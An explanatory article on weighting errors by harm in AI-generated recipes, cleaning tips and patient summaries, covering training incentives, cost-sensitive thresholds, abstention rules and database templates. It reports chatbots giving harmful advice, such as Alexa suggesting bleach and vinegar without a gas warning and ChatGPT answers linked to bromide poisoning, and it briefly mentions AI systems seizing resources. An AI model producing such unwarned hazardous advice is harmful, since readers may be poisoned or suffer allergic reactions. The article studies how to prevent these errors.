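# Asymmetric error costs for safety-critical facts in routine AI-generated text

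## Dangerous details in routine text and why average accuracy hides them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write a growing share of everyday prose, including recipes, product descriptions, washing instructions and summaries of hospital visits. Most mistakes in such prose do little harm. If a soup recipe recommends simmering for ten minutes when fifteen would be better, the soup is a bit worse. But a mistake in a few details can injure someone, and these details tend to appear in the same paragraph and the same tone as the harmless ones. Such tasks have asymmetric error costs, meaning that some mistakes do far more damage than others, so a simple count of mistakes is a poor guide to how much harm a system does.

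Routine text is text where most errors do little harm. A critical fact is a detail, such as an allergen, a dose or a hazard warning, where an error could injure a reader. A noodle recipe may call for tahini, a paste of ground sesame seeds, and a reader with a sesame allergy needs a sesame warning. A summary for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis may cover methotrexate, which these patients take once a week, and writing "daily" instead of "weekly" can kill the patient. A cleaning tip may recommend bleach in one sentence and vinegar in the next, and mixing them releases chlorine gas.

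The cleaning tip is real. WAKA's *What The Tech*, a consumer segment on an Alabama television station, asked five AI assistants how to remove black mould from the rubber door seal of a washing machine. Most of the answers recommended diluted bleach or a washing machine cleaner. Amazon's Alexa Plus recommended bleach and water, then vinegar and a wire brush for stubborn mould, without warning about combining bleach and vinegar. When the reporter pointed out that mixing the two releases toxic gas, the assistant acknowledged the danger. It gave the same advice again when asked the same question from a different account.

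Errors in critical facts come in three kinds. A wrong value is a critical fact stated incorrectly, such as "daily" for "weekly". A missing warning is a critical fact that the text should have stated but left out, as in the Alexa answer. A false warning describes a hazard that isn't there, such as a sesame notice on a recipe without sesame. A pharmacist can check a wrong value against the label. A missing warning is harder to catch. An editor who went through the Alexa answer sentence by sentence might find nothing to correct, because people do clean mould with bleach or with vinegar. A single false warning does the least damage of the three, but readers who see enough of them may stop reading warnings.

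### What training rewards

The usual way of building a language model gives no extra weight to safety-critical facts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty at each point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the tokens.

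Suppose a 300-word recipe ends with "contains sesame". A model that gives "sesame" a probability of 0.99 incurs a penalty of 0.01 for that word, and a model that gives it 0.5 incurs 0.69. Averaged over the recipe, the difference is about 0.002 per word. Suppose the recipe also uses an adjective to describe the noodles, and "silky", "glossy", "fragrant" or "springy" would do equally well. The best a model can do is give each a probability of 0.25, for a penalty of 1.39, which is twice the penalty for giving "sesame" 0.5. The penalty depends only on the probability the model gives each word, not on what happens to a reader if the word is wrong.

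Even a conjunction can make an instruction dangerous. Tech Issues Today reported that Alexa told a user to clean a washer gasket with "white vinegar, chlorine bleach, baking soda, and dish soap", and attributed the danger to the word "and". Some people in the online discussion argued that Alexa was only listing options, which would have been more plausible if the answer had said "or".

Missing warnings have a further cause. Many recipes on the web print no allergen line at all, so a model that imitates them faithfully leaves the line out too, and its average penalty is none the worse for it. (Facts that turn up only rarely in the training text are also often wrong, which is a separate problem.)

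Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers that people have written or selected, usually with the same word-by-word penalty. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Preferences and scores usually apply to the whole answer, so a rater can mark a recipe down for a missing sesame warning, but only if the rater notices the omission. A rater who does not know that tahini contains sesame will pick the recipe that reads better. A grader that takes one point off for a missing warning and one point off for a dull introduction discourages both equally. Developers can choose other weights if they know which facts should count for more.

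### Two models that must warn of sesame

A hypothetical recipe service publishes 100,000 machine-written recipes a month. Sesame is in 5,000 of them, often in tahini or hummus, so the ingredient list may not include the word "sesame". The service can choose between two models.

| Invented figures, per month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes with sesame | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Missing warnings | 100 | 500 |
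| False warnings | 950 | 95 |
| All errors | 1,050 | 595 |
| Accuracy over 100,000 recipes | 98.95% | 99.4% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A, but it leaves out five times as many sesame warnings. This happens because recipes without sesame outnumber recipes with it nineteen to one, so even a program that never mentioned sesame would be 95% accurate. Model B gives false warnings on 0.1% of the 95,000 sesame-free recipes, compared with 1% for Model A, and so makes 855 fewer errors on them. It misses 10% of the sesame recipes, compared with 2% for Model A, but that is only 400 more errors.

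The service's choice of model should depend on the error cost, a number for how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Accuracy gives an unneeded notice the same weight as an unmentioned allergen, although few people would consider them equally bad.

### Documented errors

Niszczota and Rybicka ran an early test of how a chatbot handles allergens in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, according to Mammoth Times. For *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT* (2023), they had it compose 56 diets for hypothetical people with food allergies. The requests came at four levels, from a plain one to ones that involved two allergens or a low-calorie diet. The diets were generally accurate, and the more common errors concerned portions and calories. But ChatGPT could also produce harmful diets. A 2025 review, *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, mentions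 almond milk in diets that were supposed to be nut-free. These results are historical, since the chatbot is nearly four years old.

A low average can also hide a high failure rate on one type of product. In *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, Phadungsaksawasdi, Kamolphasukchuen and Tresukosol (2026) asked GPT-4 for products free of each of 30 skin allergens, collecting the answers between September 2023 and January 2024. Of 2,250 requested recommendations, 40 (1.78%) contained the allergen. The dermatologists who checked the products could not determine the ingredients of another 195, so the true figure may be higher. Of the 15 hair dyes that GPT-4 offered as free of para-phenylenediamine, an allergen common in hair dye, nine contained it, a 60% failure rate for people with that allergy who wanted to dye their hair.

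ChatGPT's answers to direct questions about allergies showed a similar pattern. Mathes and colleagues graded 120 answers by the harm each error could do, according to a summary by the US allergists' society AAAAI, *Evaluating patient risk from ChatGPT in allergy care* (2025). ChatGPT performed well overall on accuracy, but more than half of the answers contained some error, and six (5%) contained a critical one. One of these broadly recommended hypoallergenic formula for children with confirmed cow's milk allergy, which could be life-threatening for some of them without further clarification.

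Liu, Tao and Tu (2026), in *Auditing Nutritional and Behavioral Risk in Large Language Model–Generated Dietary Recommendations*, examined a newer model on a larger scale. They combined 11 user profiles, seven dietary goals and four tones of reply into 308 requests, and sent each to OpenAI's gpt-5 eight times, producing 2,464 three-day meal plans. A program extracted the energy and macronutrients that each plan declared, compared them with guideline limits for that kind of user, and searched the text for risky phrases such as "detox". Although the combined risk score was very low, with a median of zero and a mean of 0.008 out of a maximum of 1, 26.3% of gpt-5's plans for people in the second trimester of pregnancy (about 59 of 224) declared less than the minimum of 2,200 kcal a day. For the four other models that received the same prompts, the share was between 54.0% and 83.5%.

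The audit relies on what the plans declared, and those declarations were unreliable. In a subsample, only 13 of 23 plans declared energy within 10% of what their listed foods contained. One model, Qwen3-32B, overstated energy by a median of 42%, so a plan could declare enough energy to meet the minimum even if its foods provided too little. Liu and colleagues treat their score as a screening signal because nobody has validated it against dietitians' judgement. The score does not cover allergens.

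The best-known injury in this area appears to have involved a missing warning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to cut chloride from his diet. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range. He hallucinated, tried to escape the hospital, and spent three weeks there before he recovered.

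The patient's doctors never saw the conversation. They suspect that the swap he read about was meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. If the patient received a similar answer, it may have been true for some uses but lacked the warning he needed. The doctors can't confirm this without a log, and a single case can't show how often it happens.

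When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case reported in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to its terms of use, which tell people not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth. Some years ago, a New Zealand supermarket chain's recipe bot turned water, ammonia and bleach into a recipe for lethal chloramine gas. Afterwards, according to *AI Turns Deadly*, the bot's recipes carried a similar notice telling users to rely on their own judgement. Because the notice appears on every recipe, it doesn't help users identify the dangerous ones.

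### Newer models on the same questions

Newer models do well on many of these questions when asked directly. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the bromide question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, though Illingworth criticized the answers for what they left out. A conference poster, *Guideline adherence and safety of AI chatbots in allergology*, tested ChatGPT 5.0, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Flash on written cases of allergic rhinitis, asthma and anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction. Each chatbot scored 19 or 20 out of 20 on every case, with no critical errors on anaphylaxis.

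Requests for routine text seldom include such a question. Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* relays a typical case from a Reddit user, in which ChatGPT offered a recipe for cleaning bins with vinegar and, optionally, bleach, then retracted it in capital letters as soon as the user objected. The model could state that the mixture produces chlorine gas, but did not do so when asked for a cleaning recipe.

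Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, measured a related gap in assistants that store facts about their users. In each of 125 tasks, a user mentions a personal fact and, many conversations later, makes a request that the fact should affect. For example, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and standard macarons contain almond flour. Several memory systems recalled the allergy when asked about it but failed to apply it to the recipe. GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of the tasks when the stored fact was in its input, but at most 16.0% when a retrieval system had to fetch the fact first. Such systems fetch notes that resemble the request, and "tree nuts" does not resemble "macaron". Li and colleagues chose only tasks without such a resemblance, so the 16.0% figure does not estimate performance in ordinary use. A recipe service may care more that the model still failed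 20 of the 125 tasks when the fact was in its input.

Naming the responsible ingredient is also harder than judging the dish. *FAM-Bench* (Mao, Medisetti and colleagues, 2026) gave recipes to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked whether each dish suited someone with a given health condition and which ingredients determined the answer. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both omissions and spurious answers, the models averaged 46.1 for the verdicts and 30.3 for the ingredients. Supplying lists of the relevant foods raised the ingredient score to 52.3, so much of the shortfall came from not knowing which foods matter. The tests ran the models with hidden reasoning switched off and covered illnesses such as diabetes and kidney disease, not allergies. The ingredient result is still relevant because an allergen statement contains little besides the name of the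 responsible ingredient. None of these tests counts missing allergen statements in ordinary recipes, which the recipe service would need to know.

### When average performance is enough

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about how the system behaves on average over a long period, much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can safely focus on averages in such a setting because they can retrain the system when it goes wrong and lose little in the meantime. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can cause harm that retraining cannot undo.

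His formal version uses ρ for the largest loss a single decision can cause and k for the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can train it on the results. The goal is for the total loss over T decisions, measured against a system that behaves as its developers want, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps running. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, roughly the damage the system can do before its developers correct it, is small compared with everything at stake.

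For the adjectives and simmering times in a recipe, ρ is tiny, but for the sesame warning it is large, because leaving the warning out could cause anaphylaxis. Nearly every word of a recipe is low-stakes, so a developer who classes recipes as low-stakes text will apply the low-stakes method to the warning too, where it fails. Delay in correcting the model adds to the harm. If the invented service retrains once a month, k is 100,000 recipes, and Model B will have left out 500 warnings by the time a correction arrives. The correction also depends on somebody noticing the omissions. Readers may complain about a bland sauce, but nobody complains about a missing warning until an allergic reader eats the dish and someone connects the reaction with the recipe.

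Christiano had much larger dangers in mind, such as AI systems that seize resources from people or corrupt their own training, and on that scale a single allergic reaction is low-stakes. A recipe service has less justification for using that scale, since the people it might injure are its own readers. It can still use averages if it weights each error by the harm the error could cause. A missing warning could then count as much as many false ones, and with a high enough weight Model A would score better than Model B.

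## Deciding which facts are critical and what each mistake costs

To weight errors by harm, the recipe service needs a list of the facts that could injure someone if stated wrongly, and an error cost for each possible mistake. It can take much of the list from regulators and hospitals. Setting the costs takes more judgement, although a rough figure is enough for some decisions.

### Listing the critical facts

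A developer can draw up the list by going through one type of text field by field. For each field, the developer asks what happens if the information is wrong, missing or needlessly alarming, and who would suffer. Part of the list for a recipe might look like this.

| Field | Wrong | Missing | Needlessly alarming | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergen line | Names milk when the dish contains sesame | Reader eats the allergen | Reader gives up a safe dish | People with that allergy |
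| Description | "Nut-free" on an almond cake | Usually nothing | Reader gives up a safe dish | People with a nut allergy |
| Cooking time for chicken | Undercooked meat | Reader guesses | Dry meat | Everyone, especially pregnant or frail people |
| Suitability for babies | Recommends honey for an infant | Parent may not know of the botulism risk | Parent avoids a safe food | Children under one |
| Serving suggestion | A worse dinner | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

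Most fields are not critical. Even a marketing description becomes critical if it includes a phrase such as "nut-free", because an allergic reader may rely on that phrase and skip the ingredients.

FDA's *The FASTER Act* lists the nine major allergens that manufacturers must declare on packaged foods in the United States: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and, since January 2023, sesame. The law doesn't cover recipes, but the service can use the same list as its minimum set of critical allergens.

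Allergen lists differ between countries and change over time. Britain regulates 14 allergens. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets voluntary international food standards, added sesame to its mandatory list in 2024 and moved soy to a list that each country may choose to adopt, according to Food Compliance International's *Codex publishes updated general standard for the labeling of prepackaged foods* (2025). A service with readers in several countries would do best to combine the lists. Products also change. The FDA cautions that some manufacturers have added small amounts of sesame to foods that previously had none, so a model trained on older recipes may wrongly treat a familiar brand of bread as safe.

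The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) keeps a list of high-alert drugs, which carry a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) notes that mistakes with these drugs may or may not be more common than with others, but the consequences are clearly worse. The institute therefore selects drugs by how severely an error can harm patients, rather than by how often errors occur. It drew on a survey of hospitals, error reports and expert review when it added tranexamic acid injections in 2024, according to AHRQ PSNet's *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024).

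The list of critical facts for a patient summary should include the interval between doses as well as the drug and the dose, because a wrong interval alone can be fatal. NABP, the US association of pharmacy boards, describes a patient whose prescription for 20 mg of methotrexate reached the pharmacy as "daily" instead of "weekly". The drug and the amount were correct, but the patient took it daily for a week, became ill and died about a week later.

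Lists of single substances also miss hazards that come from combining substances, such as bleach and vinegar, or from using a substance for a different purpose, such as bromide in food. For hazards that no list covers, the developer can borrow the criteria that experts used for the international allergen list. Zhou (2025) gives these as prevalence (how many people have the allergy), potency (how little of the food sets off a reaction) and severity (how bad the reaction is).

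### Grading the harm

Hospitals already have scales for the severity of a mistake. A widely used one for medication errors, from the US council NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories. Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error. In B, the error does not reach the patient. In C, it reaches the patient but causes no harm, and in D, someone has to monitor the patient or intervene to prevent harm. E and F cover temporary harm, with F involving a hospital stay. G is permanent harm, H is an error that required intervention to keep the patient alive, and I is death.

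The entry for Category B includes a note that an error of omission does reach the patient. Without this note, a developer might class a missing warning as a near miss because no false statement appeared.

The index grades an error by its actual outcome, however, so the same missing sesame warning belongs in Category C if an allergic reader eats the dish without a reaction and in Category I if the reader dies. A developer setting an error cost in advance has to consider the range of possible outcomes and how likely each one is. The index also only ranks its categories, so it doesn't establish whether a death is ten or ten thousand times as bad as a night in hospital.

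Neighbouring categories can also be hard to tell apart. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), researchers invited 550 users of an error-reporting database to classify 27 scenarios with the index. They acknowledged that people could read some of its categories as substantially similar. A developer could reasonably start with the council's own four broad groups: no error, error without harm, error with harm, and death.

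### When to warn

Once each error has a cost, the decision whether to warn follows from a rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which applies to any choice where some errors cost more than others. The rule is to take the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose the recipe service puts the cost of a missing sesame warning at 500 and the cost of a false one at 1. (These figures are invented, like the service.) Let p be the probability that a recipe contains sesame. A warning is a mistake only if the recipe has no sesame, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. Silence is a mistake only if the recipe does have sesame, so its expected cost is p × 500. Warning is better when

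1 − p < 500p, which means p > 1/501, or about 0.2%.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the general formula for the threshold, the probability above which it is better to warn. The formula is FP/(FP + FN), where FP is the cost of a false warning and FN the cost of a missing one. The service should therefore print a sesame notice even on a recipe that is 99% likely to be free of sesame. Elkan compares this to a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

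Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so 5,000 and 10 would give the same answer as 500 and 1. Each figure is the difference in harm between warning and not warning. Even a correct warning slightly inconveniences the allergic reader, who has to cook something else, so the 500 counts only the additional harm of omitting the warning.

These differences are easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a dataset of German loan applicants that came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The faulty table still leads to the right decision on each applicant, because the gap between lending and refusing is correct in both cases, but its totals are wrong. If one group has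 one applicant for each of the four outcomes and another has four borrowers who all repay, the bank's gains differ by 8 between the groups, while the table's costs differ by only 6. The recipe service could make the same mistake when comparing a month with many sesame recipes to a month with few.

Error costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. A page of "sesame-free lunchboxes" attracts readers who are allergic to sesame and trust the page, so a missing warning does more harm there than on an ordinary noodle recipe, and the threshold should be lower.

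The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and with a threshold of 0.2%, they must be accurate even when very small. If a model assigns a 0.1% chance of sesame to each recipe in a group where 1% contain it, the service will omit warnings it should give. Ling and Sheng describe a method called Empirical Thresholding that avoids this problem. The developer takes recipes with known ingredients, tries different cut-offs on the model's scores, and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The scores then only have to rank the recipes correctly.

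### When to answer and when to abstain

A service that is unsure about sesame can always include a sesame notice as a precaution. No dosing interval is a safe default in the same way, because "weekly" and "daily" are both dangerous if wrong. The service can instead abstain, either by declining to state the interval or by saying that it is not known.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive the matching rule. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −L, and an unneeded refusal, where the model could have answered, scores −C. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L and abstaining has a score of −C. The model should answer when

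p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C, which rearranges to p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

With L = 99 and C = 2, the threshold is 0.97, so a model that is 95% sure of the methotrexate interval should leave it to the pharmacist. If refusals carry no penalty, the threshold rises to 0.99. If the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the penalty for a refusal, the threshold falls to zero or below and the model should always answer, even with a wild guess, which is sensible for details like how long to simmer a soup.

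Refusals create work for other people because the reader still needs the information and will ask someone else for it. Lei and colleagues prove that setting C is equivalent to limiting the number of unneeded refusals. A hospital whose pharmacists can handle only a certain number of queries a day can therefore use that number to set C.

The formula applies to facts that the model could have supplied. If the doctor's notes don't give the interval, abstaining is the correct response and scores +1. In either case, the abstention has to be visible. A summary that omits the interval without saying so leaves the patient to guess, and the developer should count the omission as a missing critical fact.

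### Where the costs come from

Sesame allergy is uncommon, affecting more than 1.5 million Americans, or about one in 220, according to Morgan Lewis' *Sesame Becomes Newest Major Food Allergen* (2021). This rarity has little effect on the ratio between the harm of a missing warning and the harm of a false one. False warnings also matter mainly to people with the allergy, who give up food they could have eaten. If the service scales one harm down for rarity, it has to scale down the other, so it needs another basis for setting the ratio.

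Expert ratings are the quickest source of severity weights, since experts can rate a whole list in an afternoon. Experts also know about consequences that a developer would overlook. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) built weights from the severity ratings of 40 air traffic controllers, and they stress that the weights express relative criticality, not the probability of an accident. But an error that experts rate 5 out of 5 is not necessarily five times as bad as one they rate 1, and a five-point scale cannot by itself produce a ratio of 500. Ratings are good for sorting facts into tiers, but someone still has to decide how far apart the tiers are.

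In Best-Worst Scaling, judges see a few cases at a time, usually four, and pick the worst and the mildest instead of rating each one. Those two choices settle five of the six comparisons among four cases. Once judges have compared many overlapping sets, a statistical procedure called a Bradley–Terry model finds the score for each case that best accounts for all the choices. People tend to find such comparisons easier than assigning numbers, and the method works for thousands of cases.

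Lei and colleagues used it to set a cost for each of 15,000 test questions, with language models as judges. The comparisons yield only relative costs, so the researchers fixed the scale by setting the median at 2. On that scale, the costs ranged from 0.07 to 104.7. To check the costs, the researchers had 25 graduate students judge 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking and the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

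The ratios from this method measure how consistently judges rate one case as worse than another, not how much worse the harm is. If judges choose one case as worse nine times out of ten, a Bradley–Terry model scores it as nine times as severe. Nearly everyone would agree that a broken wrist is worse than a sprained one, so the method could produce an enormous ratio for that pair. The ratios also depend on the judges' instructions. Lei and colleagues had their judges imagine an ordinary adult relying on the wrong answer. An ordinary adult can eat sesame safely, so a service that copied those instructions might conclude that leaving out a sesame warning does almost no harm. Its judges should imagine a reader with a sesame allergy.

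According to Morgan Lewis, the FDA found that one in four adverse event reports involving sesame concerned products that did not declare it, and nearly half of those cases required medical attention. *Precautionary Allergen Labelling and Allergen Thresholds* (Sudworth, 2024), a paper for the board of the UK Food Standards Agency (FSA), reports that most incidents with packaged food in Britain involve faulty labelling of an intended ingredient rather than accidental contamination. A recipe that uses tahini without mentioning sesame has the same kind of omission.

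Such reports are strong evidence that a hazard belongs on the list, but weaker evidence of how much harm a missing warning does, because people rarely report omissions that turn out to be harmless. The share of reports that involved medical attention therefore probably overstates the danger of a typical omission. Incident data also contain almost nothing about false warnings, since people rarely file a report when one stops them from cooking a meal.

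Expressing the harm from an error in money allows it to be compared with the price of preventing the error. Sudworth reports that an allergen test costs about £55 to £141 per sample and that "free-from" products cost 27% more than standard ones. Converting a ratio into money can also show whether the ratio is plausible. If a false warning does 20 pence worth of harm to a reader, and a missing warning is counted as 500 times worse, then a missing warning does £100 worth of harm. If one missing warning in a thousand causes a severe reaction, and that is the only harm, the service has valued a severe reaction at £100,000. People can debate whether that amount is too low much more easily than they can debate the ratio alone.

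Measuring mistakes in money risks giving too much weight to billed expenses, such as tests, and too little to harms nobody is billed for, such as a parent's fear of the next meal. Quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1, can put a rash and a death on the same scale. But a spoiled dinner barely changes the total, so false warnings appear almost harmless.

For a recipe service, the most defensible approach is probably to rank the harms using incident data and expert judgment, then estimate how much worse each one is than the next by assigning monetary values or asking allergic readers directly.

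### Can anything make up for a missing warning?

Elkan's rule adds up the costs of errors, so if a missing warning counts 500 times as much as a false one, avoiding 501 false warnings justifies one more missing warning. Some people reject this kind of trade because they think no amount of smooth prose or spared inconvenience can make up for an allergic reaction. They would count a dangerous error as a failure whatever else the text gets right.

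The air traffic study gives this view some support. Chang and colleagues compared a score that adds the weighted parts of an instruction with one that multiplies them, so that a single serious error pulls the whole score towards zero. When a model recorded flight level 250 instead of 240, the additive score was still 0.68, while the multiplied score was 0.02. When the wording was close but the safety differed, the multiplied score matched the controllers' preferences more often (0.76 against 0.64). An additive score for recipes would have the same flaw if a lively introduction could make up for a missing allergen.

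But this view causes problems when the service has to decide under uncertainty. If no number of false warnings can outweigh a missing one, a missing warning counts as infinitely bad and the threshold for warning falls to zero. The service must then warn of sesame wherever it could conceivably be present, which is almost everywhere. Food regulators have considered that policy for "may contain" labels, which warn of accidental traces. In a later board paper, FSA (2025) reports that a label for every non-zero risk would appear on nearly all products and "therefore be meaningless". The people the absolute rule was meant to protect would lose a useful warning.

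A compromise is to set a cap, such as ten missing warnings per 100,000 recipes, and reduce false warnings as far as possible within it. Mathematically, this is much the same as putting a price on an allergic reaction, though it feels different. The proof that links C to a limit on refusals also works for other limits, so a cap on missing warnings implies a number of false warnings worth accepting to prevent one missing warning, and a stricter cap implies a higher number.

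The service can therefore use both approaches for different purposes. When it grades a finished recipe, a missing allergen should fail the recipe, however well written it is. When it decides whether to print a warning, it needs a finite ratio to weigh the harm of a missing warning against that of an unnecessary one, because both errors affect the same allergic readers and it is making the tradeoff on their behalf.

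### Who should set the numbers

The "may contain" label is a useful precedent, because regulators spent seven years deciding how much of an allergen should trigger it. The debate narrowed to two doses, ED01 and ED05, at which experts predict that 1% and 5% of people with the allergy, respectively, would have an observable reaction. An expert panel of the UN's food and health agencies estimated the risk of severe anaphylaxis to be below one in 350,000 exposures at ED01 and below one in 60,000 at ED05.

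The panel recommended ED05. According to the Allergen Bureau's *VITAL 4.0 Summary and FAQ* (2024), the experts judged that the stricter ED01 would not meaningfully reduce health risks but might limit the foods available to allergic people. Britain's Committee on Toxicity, which could not see all the data, did not accept that ED05 was as safe as ED01. Sudworth told the FSA's board that policymakers have to judge where to set any such limit, based on the evidence and how much risk they are willing to accept.

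The agency then consulted a fairly small number of allergy charities, businesses and scientists. In its 2025 paper, it recommended supporting ED05 and acknowledged that any label of this kind would leave some very sensitive people unprotected. Codex adopted its guidelines on 7 July 2026, according to FAO's *Codex adopts new guidance on "may contain" allergen labels* (2026), and Browne Jacobson's *New global standard for 'may contain' allergen labels* confirms that the guidelines use ED05.

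A recipe service can divide the work in a similar way without taking seven years. Allergists can estimate how often a missing warning would lead to a severe reaction. People with sesame allergy know best how a needless warning affects them. The company should not set the ratio alone, because mistakes affect it differently from its readers. If it thinks mainly about lawsuits, false warnings will seem harmless and it will print too many. Sudworth reports that many British consumers already suspect that "may contain" labels are there to give businesses legal cover, and that some disregard them. The company will print too few warnings if it thinks mainly about how attractive its recipes look. Publishing the ratio, along with who chose it and whom it leaves at risk, would let outsiders object.

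### If the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody will know the true ratio to within a few per cent, so the table shows what happens if 500 should have been 50 or 5,000. It applies each ratio to the two models from the invented service and to a third policy of printing a sesame notice on all 100,000 recipes.

| Cost of a missing warning (false warning = 1) | Threshold for warning | Model A, monthly cost | Model B, monthly cost | Warn on every recipe |
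|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.96% | 5,950 | 25,095 | 95,000 |
| 500 | 0.20% | 50,950 | 250,095 | 95,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 500,950 | 2,500,095 | 95,000 |

Model A is better as long as a missing warning is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false one. Few people would put the ratio lower, so the choice between the models barely depends on its exact value.

The threshold varies widely across the three ratios, but the choice of ratio changes the decision only for recipes whose probability of containing sesame is between 0.02% and 1.96%. Noodles with tahini get a warning under all three ratios, and plain boiled rice probably gets none. The uncertain cases are recipes that use a shop-bought burger bun or an unspecified spice mix. For those, guessing the ratio too low does more damage than guessing it too high. If the true ratio is 500 and the service uses 50, it can lose up to 8.8 units on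 a single recipe by staying silent when it should warn. If it uses 5,000, it can lose at most 0.9 units by warning needlessly. That favours a high guess, unless so many recipes fall in the lower part of the range that the small losses add up to more.

The calculation becomes unreliable at high ratios, such as the one in the last column, because it gives every false warning a weight of 1, however many there are. This leaves out the attention readers would lose if every recipe carried a warning. At a ratio of 500, warning on every recipe looks better than using Model B, and above about 940 it looks better than using Model A. A service considering a very high ratio should first find out how many false warnings it takes for its readers to stop paying attention.

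## Finding critical facts and checking them against a source

Once the recipe service has listed its critical facts and their error costs, it still has to get each fact right in each text. One option is to have an ordinary program write those facts instead of the language model. The allergen line of a recipe follows from the ingredients, so a program can work it out from a table. If a doctor has entered a dosing interval in a patient's record, a program can copy it into the summary, so the model can't change "weekly" to "daily".

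### Keeping the model away from the fact

In a look-up, a program fetches the fact from a maintained database and puts it into a template, a fixed sentence with slots, such as "Contains: [allergens]" or "Take [number] tablets [how often]". The model writes only the prose around the template. A blocking rule stops the text from being sent if a slot is empty or holds a value outside an allowed range.

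A template controls the form of a statement but not whether it is true. For example, "Contains: milk" fits the template even if the dish contains sesame. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), a paper on software for monitoring the side effects of drugs, calls controls on format "structural guardrails" and checks on accuracy "semantic guardrails". A hard semantic guardrail gives a yes-or-no result, such as a rule that blocks any dose above a set limit, while a soft one estimates how likely the text is to be wrong.

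The slots also need a value for "unknown". If the program leaves a slot blank both when a recipe has no allergens and when it could not identify an ingredient, the two recipes look equally safe. A better program would fill the slot with the allergens, "none of the listed allergens" or "unknown", and block any recipe marked "unknown".

Developers can instead give the model the fetched information and let it write the text, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, this method raised the completeness score of instructions by Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from 4.94 to 5.94. ChatGPT-4.0 scored 6.55. Llama's correctness score rose from 5.39 to 6.24, but that increase could have been due to chance. A model can still miscopy or omit what the program fetched, so a slot is safer for a dose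 or an allergen.

### Where look-up fails

A database can be out of date from the start. In *Leveraging Wikipedia and a Large Language Model to Develop a Knowledge Resource*, Shavit and Hanauer matched 6,693 foods from around the world with their likely allergens. They took the foods from a December 2024 copy of Wikipedia but used the older US list of eight allergens, although sesame had become the ninth almost two years earlier. A recipe service that relied on this resource would not find sesame listed as an allergen in tahini, and would get no warning that it was missing.

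Drug databases also go out of date. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe a medicine catalogue at Amazon Pharmacy that drew on RxNorm, a US government resource updated partially every week and fully every month. New products could reach the market between updates, so the team added a directory that the FDA updates daily. The combined catalogue covered about 99% of the pharmacy's medicines. For the rest, a program needs to stop or ask a person.

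Ingredient databases miss some ingredients. *Managing Food Allergies in Dining Establishments* warns that sauces and dressings can contain nut or shellfish derivatives that a menu doesn't mention, and that shared equipment can carry allergens into an otherwise safe dish. An ingredient table can't show contamination from equipment. A cleaning service needs a table of pairs that are dangerous to combine, such as bleach and vinegar.

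Other facts depend on the reader. Honey is safe for most adults but not for a baby, and a normal dose of a drug can be too high for someone with failing kidneys. The database can store such conditions, but the program can apply them only if it has information about the reader. A public recipe page usually has none, so it should print the condition itself ("not for children under one").

### From ingredients to an allergen line

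If the model writes the recipe, including its ingredients, a program has to extract the critical facts from the finished text before it can check them. The developer first defines the fields, which for an ingredient might be quantity, unit, name and brand. The program then marks the words that fill each field and normalises them, so that "soya sauce" and "soy sauce" become one name. It expands compound ingredients into their parts and looks up the allergens in each part.

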